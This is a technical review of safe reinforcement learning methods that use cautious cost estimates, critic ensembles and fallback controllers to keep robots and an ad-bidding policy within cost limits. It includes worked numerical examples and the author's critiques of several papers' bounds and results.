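Wu and colleagues say an advantage of CAL is that it has few settings to tune. They kept k at 0.5 on every task except PointPush1, where they used 0.8. But they set ρ to 10 on six tasks, 100 on one and 1,000 on two, which supports *CSPO*'s warning about tuning.

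### The advertising trial

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a target return on its spending. The goal is to maximise total payments to the platform while meeting every target. The policy multiplies each bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

The trial lasted four weeks and produced 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. The policy changed only between weeks, so a policy that broke the constraint would keep breaking it for days. Each advertiser switched between policies from different algorithms to make the comparison fairer.

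The table compares CAL with CUP, an on-policy method that had the highest payments of the four alternatives in every week.

| Week | CAL payments | CAL violations | CUP payments | CUP violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 656.31 | 30.55% | 433.33 | 31.86% |
| 2 | 372.51 | 23.04% | 116.89 | 22.63% |
| 3 | 208.65 | 18.15% | 59.47 | 20.88% |
| 4 | 226.37 | 17.26% | 95.80 | 19.50% |

CAL had the highest payments throughout and the lowest violation rate in the last two weeks. It is hard to judge how large its lead in payments was, because Wu and colleagues normalised the figures to protect company data. One method's payments in week 3 are exactly 0, which suggests that they subtracted a constant, in which case the ratios between payments mean little.

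Violation rates fell for all five methods, so CAL's caution cannot explain the whole improvement, and CAL's rate was still about one in six in the last week. The constraint also differs from the robot's because its "cost" is negative revenue, so every episode starts in violation and meets its target only as sales come in. The trial shows that CAL can work at scale with infrequent updates, but it is weak evidence that CAL can prevent accidents.

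### Adjusting caution to measured costs

CAL always adds a margin, even if the average prediction is already too high. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* that cost estimates can err in either direction. They trained the Hopper robot with λ fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, using the lower, the higher or the average of two critics' predictions. The estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, depending on λ, and none of the three rules was accurate throughout.

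Their method, Adaptive Ensemble C-learning (AEC), trains N cost critics and chooses which of their predictions to average in the training target. An integer K controls the choice. If K is positive, AEC drops the K lowest predictions, and if K is negative, it drops the highest ones instead. For predictions of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 12, the results are:

| K | Predictions averaged | Next-state cost in the target |
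|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 6 |
| −2 | 6, 7, 7 | 6.67 |
| 0 | all five | 8 |
| 2 | 7, 8, 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |

To set K, the algorithm runs a test episode with the current policy. It compares the critics' predictions with the discounted costs that followed, and a feedback controller turns the average error into a new K. The controller has to lower K when the predictions are too high, which requires negative gains in the formula as printed.

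Zhang and colleagues prove that raising K raises the expected estimate and, with enough critics, can move it from too low to too high. The proof assumes that M actions have equal true rewards and costs, and that the critics' errors are independent and spread evenly between −τ and τ. For the highest K, the paper gives γτ(1 + 2t) as a lower bound on the bias, where t is between 0 and 1 and depends on M and N. This cannot be right, because errors of at most τ cannot produce a bias above γτ. By symmetry with their result for the lowest K, the bound should be γτ(2t − 1).

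The corrected bound still supports the conclusion if N is large enough. With ten actions and ten critics, t is about 0.75, so the bias is at least 0.5γτ and the highest K produces an overestimate. With two critics, t is about 0.27 and the bound is negative, so even the higher prediction may be too low. Robots with continuous actions have no fixed M, so the theorem gives only a rough idea of how many critics they need.

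AEC also changes how λ responds to cost. The limit applies to a whole episode, but a random batch from the replay buffer includes states from the middle and end of episodes, where less cost may remain. AEC therefore keeps a separate buffer of first states and adjusts λ using the predicted cost from those states. Without this buffer, the agent's cost stayed far below the limit in a walking task and went well above it in a swimming task.

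Zhang and colleagues tested AEC on nine robotics tasks, with five seeds per task. Five tasks have speed limits, two have a robot run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, and two have it drive to a goal past hazards. The version built on Soft Actor-Critic got a higher reward than all five on-policy methods on every task, with an average cost below the limit. On one circle task, its reward was 3,636, compared with 763 for the best on-policy method. A second version, which uses quantile critics, slightly exceeded the cost limit on four tasks.

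Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. On the PointGoal1 driving task, the first version's average cost was 2.9, with a standard deviation of 1.3 and a limit of 3. The comparison with other off-policy methods is also more limited, since it covers only the two circle tasks. In separate tests on two tasks, averaging all the critics instead of adapting K made learning less stable.

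AEC and CAL use their critics for different purposes. AEC corrects the average error of the estimates with a single K for all states, and the policy uses an ordinary prediction without a margin. AEC's critics all share one target, which tends to remove disagreement about later costs. AEC also needs test episodes, which incur real costs on a real robot. If accidents are rare, most test episodes contain none, and the controller may lower K when it should raise it.

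Liu and colleagues use a simpler correction based on the same kind of measurement. They subtract the average cost of recent episodes from the critic's average prediction, and subtract the difference from the critic's estimates. They caution that this is only a heuristic, because the two averages come from different states. Neither correction can identify a particular unfamiliar action whose cost the critics underestimate.

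### Later comparisons

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested the other group's methods. Later studies of CAL agree that it is safe, but they often find that it earns much less reward than the original results suggest.

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) compared CAL with a plain Lagrangian method on speed-limited running tasks. The plain method broke the limit with three of four robots. CAL was safer but learned more slowly, especially with the hopper and the humanoid. On four hard navigation tasks, the limit allowed a cost of 10 per episode, but CAL ended with almost no cost and a much lower return than the paper's own method.

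They attribute this to CAL lowering its reward estimates and raising its cost estimates independently, which can be more cautious than necessary if the errors in the two are related. In COP-Q, their method, each critic predicts both reward and cost, and the correlation between the predictions is used to reduce the pessimism about reward but not about cost. The gains were largest for the humanoid, where the correlation was also strongest.

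The number of updates per step may matter too. Li and colleagues note in their work on optimistic exploration that CAL's original running tasks had a cost at every step, equal to the robot's speed. In their own versions, the cost is 1 above the speed limit and 0 below it. They report that with such costs, many updates per step quickly make CAL too cautious, so they made only one update per step.

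This cannot be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also made 20 updates per step on the Safety Gym tasks, where costs are rare too, and CAL still earned competitive rewards. In the COP-Q experiments, CAL was too cautious with only one update per step. The studies also used different simulators and implementations, and none isolates the cause.

Later work has kept the quadratic penalty more often than CAL's exact settings. Li and colleagues use it in their exploration method with ρ = 10 on all tasks, and COP-Q uses it under a cost limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines an augmented Lagrangian with two cost critics and a network that produces a separate multiplier for each state.

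### Choosing k and E

A reasonable starting point is CAL's settings of k = 0.5, with four critics for running tasks and six for navigation. A designer can then freeze the policy, run test episodes, and compare their average discounted cost with both the limit and the average bound.

- If the measured cost is above the limit and the bound is not, the bound is too low. A higher k helps if σ is reasonably large. If σ is close to zero, the critics share an error, and the designer needs better data or a correction from measured costs.
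- If the bound is at the limit and the measured cost is far below it, the margin is too large, and a lower k should raise the reward.
- If both are far below the limit and the reward is still poor, k is probably not the main problem. The policy may not have found the rewarding behaviour yet, or λ may still be high from earlier violations.

Li and colleagues convert the limit per episode to the critics' discounted scale by multiplying it by (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)), where T is the number of steps in an episode. With their navigation settings of T = 400 and γ = 0.975, a limit of 10 per episode becomes 1.

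With a higher k, the designer needs more critics, because k also multiplies the noise in σ. With four critics, the standard error of σ is about 40%, so the margin is typically off by 0.2σ at k = 0.5 and by 0.8σ at k = 2. Extra critics need not add much training time. In the study of diffusion policies, CAL's training time on Safety Gym was 11.2 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for a plain Lagrangian version of SAC. The designer should check k again after changing the number of critics, their initial weights or the number of updates per step, since each can change σ.

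The right value of the penalty strength ρ depends on the units of cost. If the units are one tenth as large, every cost is ten times as large and its square a hundred times as large, so ρ has to be a hundred times smaller to have the same effect.

Preventing the critics from predicting negative costs also helps. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a floor at zero, a cost critic's predictions fell to about −800 when the possible range was 0 to 100, and the reward collapsed. With an ensemble, however, a floor can hide uncertainty. If the floor raises every critic's prediction for an unfamiliar action to zero, σ is also zero, and no value of k will add a margin.

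## Using cautious estimates to restrict actions

A Lagrangian method discourages costly and uncertain actions, but the policy can still choose one. A designer can therefore add a check before each action. The policy proposes an action, a critic estimates its cost, and the agent either carries it out or does something else.

The designer also has to decide what happens after a refusal. If the estimated cost of driving through an unfamiliar doorway is too high, the robot could draw another action from its policy, drive more slowly, blend its steering with that of a simple controller, or let that controller take over completely.

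### Drawing another action

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, draw again. They study tasks in which a catastrophic failure ends the episode. The cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure, which the designer wants to keep below a limit χ. They don't use an ensemble. They train a single critic to overestimate the probability of failure, with the loss

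α · ( E_data[Q_C(s,a)] − E_policy[Q_C(s,a)] ) + ½ · E_data[ (Q_C(s,a) − y)² ]

Both averages in the first part use states from the replay buffer, but E_data takes its actions from the buffer and E_policy takes them from the current policy. The last term is the ordinary prediction error for a training target y. Minimising the loss raises the estimates for actions that the policy prefers and lowers them for actions common in the data. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

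With a finite list of actions and a separate table entry for each, the estimate that minimises the loss is

Q_C(s,a) = y + α · ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 )

where β(a|s) is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose the robot turned left in 90% of the recorded cases and right in 10%, and the current policy turns each way half the time. With α = 0.05, the estimate for turning right rises by 0.2 and the estimate for turning left falls by 0.02. The average over the policy's actions is then 0.09 too high, but the estimate for one of the actions is slightly too low.

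Unlike ensemble disagreement, this margin depends on the ratio of π to β and not on the amount of data. Ten right turns out of a hundred give the same margin as ten thousand out of a hundred thousand, though an ensemble would normally disagree less in the second case. But the loss raises the estimate for a rare action even if several critics would all make the same mistake about it.

The agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it if Q_C(s,a) is at most

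ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − F)

where F is the average failure rate in the previous round of data collection. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and F = 0.04, the threshold is 0.0006. The algorithm starts with F = χ, so the first threshold is zero, and it becomes negative whenever the recent failure rate is above the limit. Any action with a positive estimate then fails the check.

In practice, the agent draws up to 100 actions. If none passes the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. As the paper describes this step, the agent also takes the action with the lowest estimate when some do pass, in which case the threshold wouldn't affect the choice. Picking the lowest of 100 estimates also brings back the selection bias that the critic's training is meant to counteract.

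Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after a policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, and δ is the maximum size of the update. The choice of the next action changes the probability of failure. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of this change, and ε_C is the largest expected size of the change in any state under the new policy.

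As in the bound for MICE, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.0007 or the overestimate Δ is large enough to offset the last term. An overestimate of 0.001 would subtract 0.1 from the bound. The bound therefore relies on the critic's estimates being too high, which the loss encourages but doesn't ensure for a neural network.

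In five simulated robot domains, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe exploration methods. They acknowledge that an agent learning entirely online can't avoid every failure, because it learns about danger only from a signal it receives when it fails.

### Comparing candidates with the remaining budget

Kwon and colleagues apply Latent Q-Barrier Shielding, their check against the remaining budget, to a fixed policy that adapts to new tasks by taking the history of earlier episodes as input. In their navigation tasks, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map during training and near the edges in the tests. The agent could not sense either directly, so it had to infer their positions from past rewards and costs.

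For a robot with continuous actions, the policy proposes eight candidates. Four critics predict the future cost of each, and the algorithm uses the largest prediction, Q⁺. It then gives each candidate the weight

exp( −max{0, Q⁺(s,a) − B} )

where B is the remaining budget, and draws one at random in proportion to these weights. With a budget of 5 and two candidates with predicted costs of 4 and 7, the weights are 1 and 0.14, so the agent picks the first candidate 88% of the time. If the predictions are 8 and 9, both exceed the budget, and the agent picks the first 73% of the time. This soft rule never refuses a candidate completely.

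A hard version accepts only candidate actions within the budget and, if there are none, takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The two versions performed similarly on most tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the hard version had a higher return but a higher cost. Kwon and colleagues suggest that when a candidate's predicted cost is close to the budget, a small error can change whether it is accepted.

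The check that Kwon and colleagues ran is more lenient than these formulas suggest, because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. In the first example, a factor of 1.5 raises the budget from 5 to 7.5, so the candidate with a predicted cost of 7 is no longer penalised. This offsets part of the caution from taking the largest prediction. The bound they prove on the safety margin applies to the original budget.

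The table compares the average cost per episode with that of SCARED, the policy to which they added the check.

| Task | SCARED | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Point robot navigation | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| Car navigation | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| Ant running | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah running | 1.84 | 0.35 |

Return rose by 46% in the grid and by 31% for the ant, but fell by 39% for HalfCheetah. The figures for the point robot and the car leave out the first few episodes, when the agent knows least about the new layout and the version with the check had higher costs than SCARED. When Kwon and colleagues varied the budget, violations occurred only at budgets near zero.

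The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the version with the check also trained with extra losses, which shape the representation the policy uses.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often predictions on the test tasks had no Bellman error, meaning each was at least as large as the cost just incurred plus the discounted lowest prediction for the next step.

| Task | Average of four critics | Largest of four |
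|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot navigation | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Car navigation | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| Ant running | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| HalfCheetah running | 72.8% | 70.5% |

Taking the largest prediction helped on three tasks and hurt on two. It can hurt because it also raises the prediction for the next step, which the current prediction has to cover. Even a prediction with no Bellman error can be too low, because the prediction for the next step may also be too low. Kwon and colleagues therefore call the maximum a heuristic.

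### Blending with a known controller

A racing car can't simply reject an action and wait, because it has to steer somehow. Cramer and colleagues combine a learned policy with a hand-designed controller that follows the centre line of the track at up to 8 metres per second. Their method, CHEQ, applies the action

w · (learned action) + (1 − w) · (controller's action)

and sets the weight w according to the disagreement between five critics. If σ is below 0.03, the learned policy has full control (w = 1). Above that, w falls in a straight line until it reaches 0.2 at σ = 0.15, where it stays. With σ = 0.09, for example, w is 0.6 at the next step.

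The critics predict reward, which includes penalties for touching the edge of the track and for leaving it. There is no cost limit, and the average prediction doesn't affect w, so the learned policy would keep full control even if all five critics predicted the same low reward for an action because it would end in a crash. The critics also share one training target, so σ can miss uncertainty about later parts of the track.

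Blending complicates learning, as Cramer and colleagues show with a cart that balances a pole and a controller that always pushes left. When they trained the policy as if it alone determined the combined action, it learned to apply no force while the pole was upright, and the controller then pushed the pole over. CHEQ therefore stores the learned policy's own action and gives w to the policy and the critics as an input, so the policy can learn to compensate for the controller.

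Even so, a mixture of two good actions can be a bad one. If the learned policy steers left around an obstacle and the controller steers right, the averaged action may lead straight into it. This matters less on an empty race track.

Cramer and colleagues trained each method on one track for 1.5 million steps, with ten random seeds, and counted a failure whenever the car left the track. With 20 updates per step, CHEQ averaged fewer than 20 failures per run. The controller alone never left the track, but it drove more slowly.

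They then tested the ten trained policies on ten new tracks. The controller alone completed every track, while CHEQ completed 95 of 100 runs. A version of CHEQ trained with one update per step completed 97. In the failed runs, σ rose and control shifted to the controller as intended, but the controller couldn't recover.

A controller that is safe when it drives from the start may not be safe in a situation that a faster policy has created. Cramer and colleagues partly anticipated this and made the controller brake more gently at high speed, to avoid sudden braking in a curve after a handover. The learned policy also keeps a weight of 20% even when disagreement is at its highest, so the controller never has full control of the car.

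### Widening the limits gradually

Another option is to keep the agent from reaching high speeds before it has learned to handle them. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the critics become more certain. The method assumes that slow driving is safe.

RACER trains an ensemble of critics that each predict a distribution of future return, in which a crash is a low outcome. It pools these distributions and takes the CVaR, for example over the worst tenth of outcomes. Suppose the return is 10 without a rollover and 0 with one. Four critics predict no chance of a rollover, and a fifth predicts a 50% chance. Averaging the five critics' separate CVaRs gives 8. In the pooled distribution, a rollover has a 10% chance and fills the worst tenth, so the CVaR is 0. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling first never gives a higher value than averaging the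 separate CVaRs, and the gap grows when the critics' predictions of the worst outcomes differ.

A simulated rollover also shows this. Shortly before it, only one critic had detected the danger. The average predicted return remained fairly high, but the pooled CVaR dropped sharply.

The policy learns to maximise this CVaR, and RACER then limits the speed it requests. If v⁻ and v⁺ are the current limits, m is the midpoint between them and h is half the distance, the speed that the car receives is

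m + h · tanh( (requested speed − m) / h )

With limits of 0 and 2 metres per second, a request for 3 becomes 1.96, while a request for 1.2 hardly changes. If the upper limit, v⁺, rises to 4, the request for 3 becomes 2.92. The algorithm adjusts v⁺ in the direction that increases the average CVaR over recorded states. Unfamiliar speeds usually have a low CVaR because the critics disagree about them, and this tends to keep v⁺ from rising. An extra term in the critics' loss also widens their predicted distributions for actions beyond the limit, so some of the caution comes from the loss itself, as with the overestimating critic.

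Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on a one-tenth-scale car that learned to drive a figure-eight course outdoors. RACER had two failures during training, neither at more than 2 metres per second, while ordinary Soft Actor-Critic had four, two of them above that speed. RACER's final average speed was 3.32 metres per second, compared with 2.92 for Soft Actor-Critic. RACER had exactly half as many failures, although Stachowicz and Levine describe the reduction in their introduction as more than half. Such small counts could easily differ by chance.

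The simulations are stronger evidence. The table shows the average number of failures in 250,000 training steps, over five runs.

| Method | Flat terrain | Bumpy terrain | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| Safety critic with resampling | 245 | 265 | 63 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without changing limits | 108 | 152 | 26 |

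Both parts of RACER reduced failures, and its final speed was similar with and without them. The safety critic in the table rejects actions much as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method does, and it helped only a little on the driving tasks. Stachowicz and Levine point out that the original version trains on unfiltered, unsafe data, which they didn't have. An effective check also leaves the critic fewer bad actions to learn from.

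RACER applies the same speed limit everywhere, so the limit can be too high for a particular slope or curve. The policy has to slow down there by itself. Stachowicz and Levine say they aim to reduce failures, not to provide a true safety constraint.

### Switching while a safe way out remains

CHEQ hands over when its critics disagree, without estimating whether the controller can still cope. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, base the decision on exactly this estimate. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a safe but unambitious policy π₀, which comes from a simulator or from recorded data. For each proposed action, a critic predicts the cost of taking that action once and following π₀ from then on:

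Q(s,a) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( c(s_t,a_t) + κ · ‖σ_n(s_t,a_t)‖ ) ]

The prediction comes from a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. After n episodes, σ_n is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and the coefficient κ converts this uncertainty into extra cost. At step t of an episode, with C_t as the discounted cost so far, the agent takes the proposed action if

C_t + γᵗ · Q(s_t,a_t) < d

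and otherwise follows π₀. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and γᵗ is 0.9. An action with a predicted cost of 6 brings the total to 9.4, so the agent takes it. An action with a predicted cost of 7 would bring it to 10.3, so π₀ takes over.

If the predictions are high enough, an accepted action always leaves the agent in a state from which π₀ can stay within the budget. The uncertainty penalty accumulates over future steps, as a margin in a training target does. The accumulation is intentional here because the estimate has to allow for model errors at every later step.

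Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within d in every training episode. (In this theorem, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.) The theorem has several conditions:

- The environment follows a fixed function of state and action, plus independent Gaussian noise.
- This function, the reward and the cost change only gradually, at rates with known upper limits.
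- The function also belongs to a class of smooth functions, with a known bound on its complexity, so that data from one place are informative about others.
- π₀ satisfies the cost limit from the usual starting states under every model that is plausible before learning.
- The learned model is calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within β_n · σ_n of the model's prediction for all states and actions, in every episode.

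Disagreement between critics provides none of these. An ensemble produces a σ, but it can't show that the true value lies within a given multiple of σ from the estimate, and it can't produce a safe fallback policy. The calibration condition is especially hard to meet because it covers states the agent has never visited.

The theorem also requires a large uncertainty penalty:

κ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √D) · β_N / ω

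where C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the bound on the kernel (the function that defines smoothness), D is the number of state variables, and ω is the standard deviation of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 10, β_N = 1 and ω = 0.1, κ is about 4,100. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 4 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

In practice, Wendl and colleagues use an ensemble of neural networks as the model and take the standard deviation of its predictions as σ_n. They report that this was reliable in their experiments and mention that one can recalibrate such models afterwards. But the proof doesn't cover an ensemble unless it is calibrated.

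SOOPER trains its policy in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the switch to π₀ would occur. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what π₀ would earn from that point, so the policy learns to avoid the switch when it can earn more on its own. The policy also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and as σ_n shrinks, the agent needs π₀ less often. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions as before, the total reward lost during learning relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

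On five simulated tasks where the environment behaved differently from the one π₀ had trained in, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Every method started from the same π₀, and none of the others that stayed within the limit earned a clearly higher reward. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it learned a pole-balancing task from camera images, and when π₀ was learned from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

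Finally, Wendl and colleagues trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a policy from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one course and one kind of obstacle. The cost limit and the theorem both concern expected cost, so they don't rule out a single episode with a high cost. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states for future work.

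### When no action is acceptable

The table compares what the systems do when their estimates are unfavourable, and what the designer has to provide.

| System | Decision based on | Response | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Safety Critics | One overestimating critic | Draw again, then take the lowest estimate | A signal for each failure |
| Latent Q-Barrier | Largest of four cost predictions | Favour cheaper candidates | Training tasks that prepare the critics for new ones |
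| CHEQ | Disagreement about reward | Give the controller up to 80% of the weight | A controller that can recover |
| RACER | CVaR of pooled returns | Keep speed low | A range of actions that is safe |
| SOOPER | Cost so far plus cautious cost of the fallback | Follow π₀ | A safe policy and a calibrated model |

Suppose the robot is driving fast towards a wall and can't stop in time. Taking the action with the lowest cost estimate may still reduce the damage, since only the ranking of the estimates has to be correct. In unfamiliar surroundings, however, the lowest estimate may be the one with the largest error. Extra caution doesn't help if it raises all the estimates equally. With a budget of 5, for example, the soft rule of Latent Q-Barrier gives the same choice between candidates with predicted costs of 8 and 9 as between candidates with predicted costs of 18 and 19.

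A fallback policy avoids the need to rank bad actions, but only if it takes over early enough. Wendl and colleagues consider an earlier method, MASE, too restrictive because it assumes that an emergency stop is available in every state. A slow robot on a flat floor may have such a stop, but a fast car needs distance to brake. The check therefore has to block acceleration several steps before the car would hit a wall, while braking can still prevent the collision.

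## When pessimism helps and when it hurts in unexplored regions

An upper bound on cost makes an agent avoid regions where its critics disagree, whether or not those regions are dangerous. Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 10 reaches an unfamiliar doorway. Two critics predict future costs of 5 and 11 for driving through it, so the average μ is 8 and the disagreement σ is 3. With a caution coefficient of k = 1, the bound is 11, which is above the limit, so the robot stays out. The table shows the result for two possible true costs, and for two critics that both predict almost no cost.

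| True cost | μ | σ | Bound (k = 1) | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 3 | 11 | stay out | the robot avoids harm |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 11 | stay out | the robot misses a safe route |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | drive through | the robot incurs the full cost |

When the true cost is 30, a bound of 11 is far too low, but it still prevents the harm because it is above the limit. The bound would reach the true cost only if k were about 7.3. Pessimism can therefore protect an agent even where the bound's coverage is poor, as long as the critics disagree enough to push the bound over the limit.

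Such protection matters most early in training. *SHAPO* (2026) points out that an agent at this stage inevitably visits states it knows little about, and argues that policy updates should be pessimistic about this lack of knowledge. Its method, sharpness-aware optimisation, trains a network to perform well even if its weights change slightly in the worst direction. Applying this to the policy improved safe exploration more than applying it to the critic.

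According to Gao and colleagues, overestimating cost discourages unsafe exploration in high-cost regions but can discourage useful exploration elsewhere. The robot can't determine from the disagreement σ which kind of region is behind the doorway.

### How avoidance preserves uncertainty

Suppose the true cost is 4. A robot with k = 1 stays out and collects no data about the doorway, so its predictions are still 5 and 11 the next time it gets there. A robot with k = 0.5 has a bound of 9.5, so it drives through and incurs a cost of 4. If training on this experience changes the predictions to 4 and 6, μ falls to 5 and σ to 1. The bound is then 5.5 for k = 0.5 and 6 for k = 1, so even the more cautious robot would accept the route if it had these predictions.

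In this example, the decision changes at k = (10 − 8)/3 ≈ 0.67. An overestimate of cost can last indefinitely because the policy avoids the experience that would correct it, so a small difference in caution can have a lasting effect on what the agent learns.

The strength of this loop depends on where the algorithm uses the bound. A check that refuses every action with a bound above 10 never lets the policy use the doorway, whose bound is 11. The Lagrangian method CAL limits only the policy's average bound, so if a familiar route has a bound of 5, the policy can use the doorway five times out of six and keep the average at 10.

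The loop is also weaker where the robot can explore gradually. On an open floor, small random variations in its actions take it slightly beyond familiar ground. The new data reduce the critics' disagreement just past the edge, so the area the robot accepts grows. This doesn't work at a doorway if the robot has to go all the way through to learn anything about the other side.

Even after the agent visits a region, its cost estimate there may change slowly. In their navigation experiments, Li and colleagues used random batches of 256 transitions, so once the replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions, each one is drawn about once every 390 updates.

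The uncertainty measure also has to respond to new data. Some agents use dropout: they randomly switch off parts of a network and treat the variation in its predictions as uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with a fixed dropout rate, copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves this variation unchanged. A robot relying on this measure could therefore repeat the same safe experiences many times without becoming more certain.

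One way to break the loop is to separate exploration from real data collection. Wendl and colleagues explore optimistically in a learned model. On the real system, a cautious rule switches control to a fallback policy when necessary.

### When is a visit worth the risk?

A robot with k = 0.5 drives through the doorway whether the true cost is 4 or 30, because the critics' predictions are the same in both cases. If the cost is 30, one visit incurs as much cost as the limit allows over three episodes. The robot would then need five more episodes with a cost of 6 each to bring its average back to the limit of 10.

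A simple rule illustrates the trade-off, although it isn't an established algorithm. Let p be the chance that the region is dangerous, H the harm from visiting it if it is, and G the gain from learning that it is safe. If one visit settles the question, it is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p) · G > p · H, or p < G / (G + H)

G and H must be in the same units. Suppose a safe doorway would earn the robot 1 extra reward in each of its next 100 episodes, so G is 100. If the weight on cost is λ = 0.5, a cost of 30 equals a loss of 15 reward, so H is 15. The visit is worthwhile if p is below 100/115, or 87%. With only five episodes left, G is 5 and the threshold drops to 25%. The same risk can therefore make sense early in training but not near the end.

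Irreversible harm changes this conclusion. Suppose the doorway leads to a staircase and a fall would destroy the robot. The robot would then also lose the reward from its familiar routes, say 8 per remaining episode. With 100 episodes left, H is 15 + 800 = 815 and the threshold is 11%. With five left, H is 55 and the threshold is 8%. A longer future no longer favours exploration much, because it increases the possible loss along with the possible gain.

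Irreversible risks accumulate. If each of 20 doorways has a 5% chance of destroying the robot, it has a 36% chance of surviving all of them. If the robot could seriously injure a person, the designer may decide that no reward can compensate for that harm. The designer then has to set a fixed limit on the probability of injury over the whole training run, or have someone inspect the region first.

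An ensemble doesn't provide p. Two critics that predict costs of 5 and 11 may have no information about the staircase. Treating their predictions as a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 would still give a 25% chance of a cost above 10 and practically no chance of a cost of 30 or more. The bound also leaves out G, so a robot with k = 1 refuses the doorway whether going through would save a second or an hour.

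A designer can assign a very high cost to irreversible harm, but the critics will learn that cost only if the data contain such harm or something similar.

### When critics agree because they have seen no costs

Suppose the robot has driven for 50,000 steps without touching a hazard. Every recorded cost is zero, so each critic's training target is γ times its own prediction for the next state. Predicting zero for every state and action fits these data perfectly. The critics can therefore all predict zero, even in places the robot has never visited.

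*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero for all states in an environment with no rewards. Giving each critic a different random sample of the data doesn't help, since every sample contains only zeros. As a result, a reward-seeking agent lacks curiosity about new places. The same problem in cost critics makes a cost-averse agent lack caution there.

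Raising k helps little when σ is this small. For the critics that agree in the table at the start of this section, k would have to be about 99 for the bound to reach the limit of 10.

Raising the penalty weight λ may not help if the data for the learned cost model don't include the unsafe event. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Because the unsafe event is missing from the data, the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the policy picks the unsafe one. Even if the algorithm updates λ from real costs, the unsafe action scores 1 − λ · 0 = 1 and the safe one scores 0, however large λ becomes. The measured violations reveal a problem, but the cost model gives the policy no signal for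 correcting it.

The critics can start to learn from a violation once it enters the replay buffer, but this may take a while when costs are rare. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that in navigation tasks a robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so most updates contain little information about near misses. A robot that repeatedly passes a centimetre from a hazard records the same zero cost as one crossing an empty floor.

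A few safe visits can also lead the critics to agree on a cost that is too low. Suppose crossing a damaged floor has a 10% chance of an accident with a cost of 300. The expected cost is 30, but the chance that five crossings pass without an accident is 59%. In that case, the critics would predict a low cost because the real data from those crossings supports it.

CAL's bound on PointButton2 may be an example of this, since it was not too high early in training and Wu and colleagues attribute that to rare costs. On Hopper, the bound did start out too high. The cost there was the robot's speed at every step, so the critics had non-zero costs to learn from immediately.

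Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with COX-Q, their method for exploring under a cost limit. They tested it on five navigation tasks, with ten random seeds each and a cost limit of 10 per episode. COX-Q had five cost critics and used an upper bound based on the worst half of the predicted outcomes. Its cost estimates were still too low early in training, when both training and test costs exceeded the limit. The bias later approached zero, and the costs fell below the limit.

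To test whether exploration was responsible, Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with a version that had the same critics but no optimistic exploration, and with a version that used ORAC's exploration rule. All three performed similarly in the navigation tasks. They conclude that when costs are rare, underestimated cost is the main bottleneck, more than how the agent explores.

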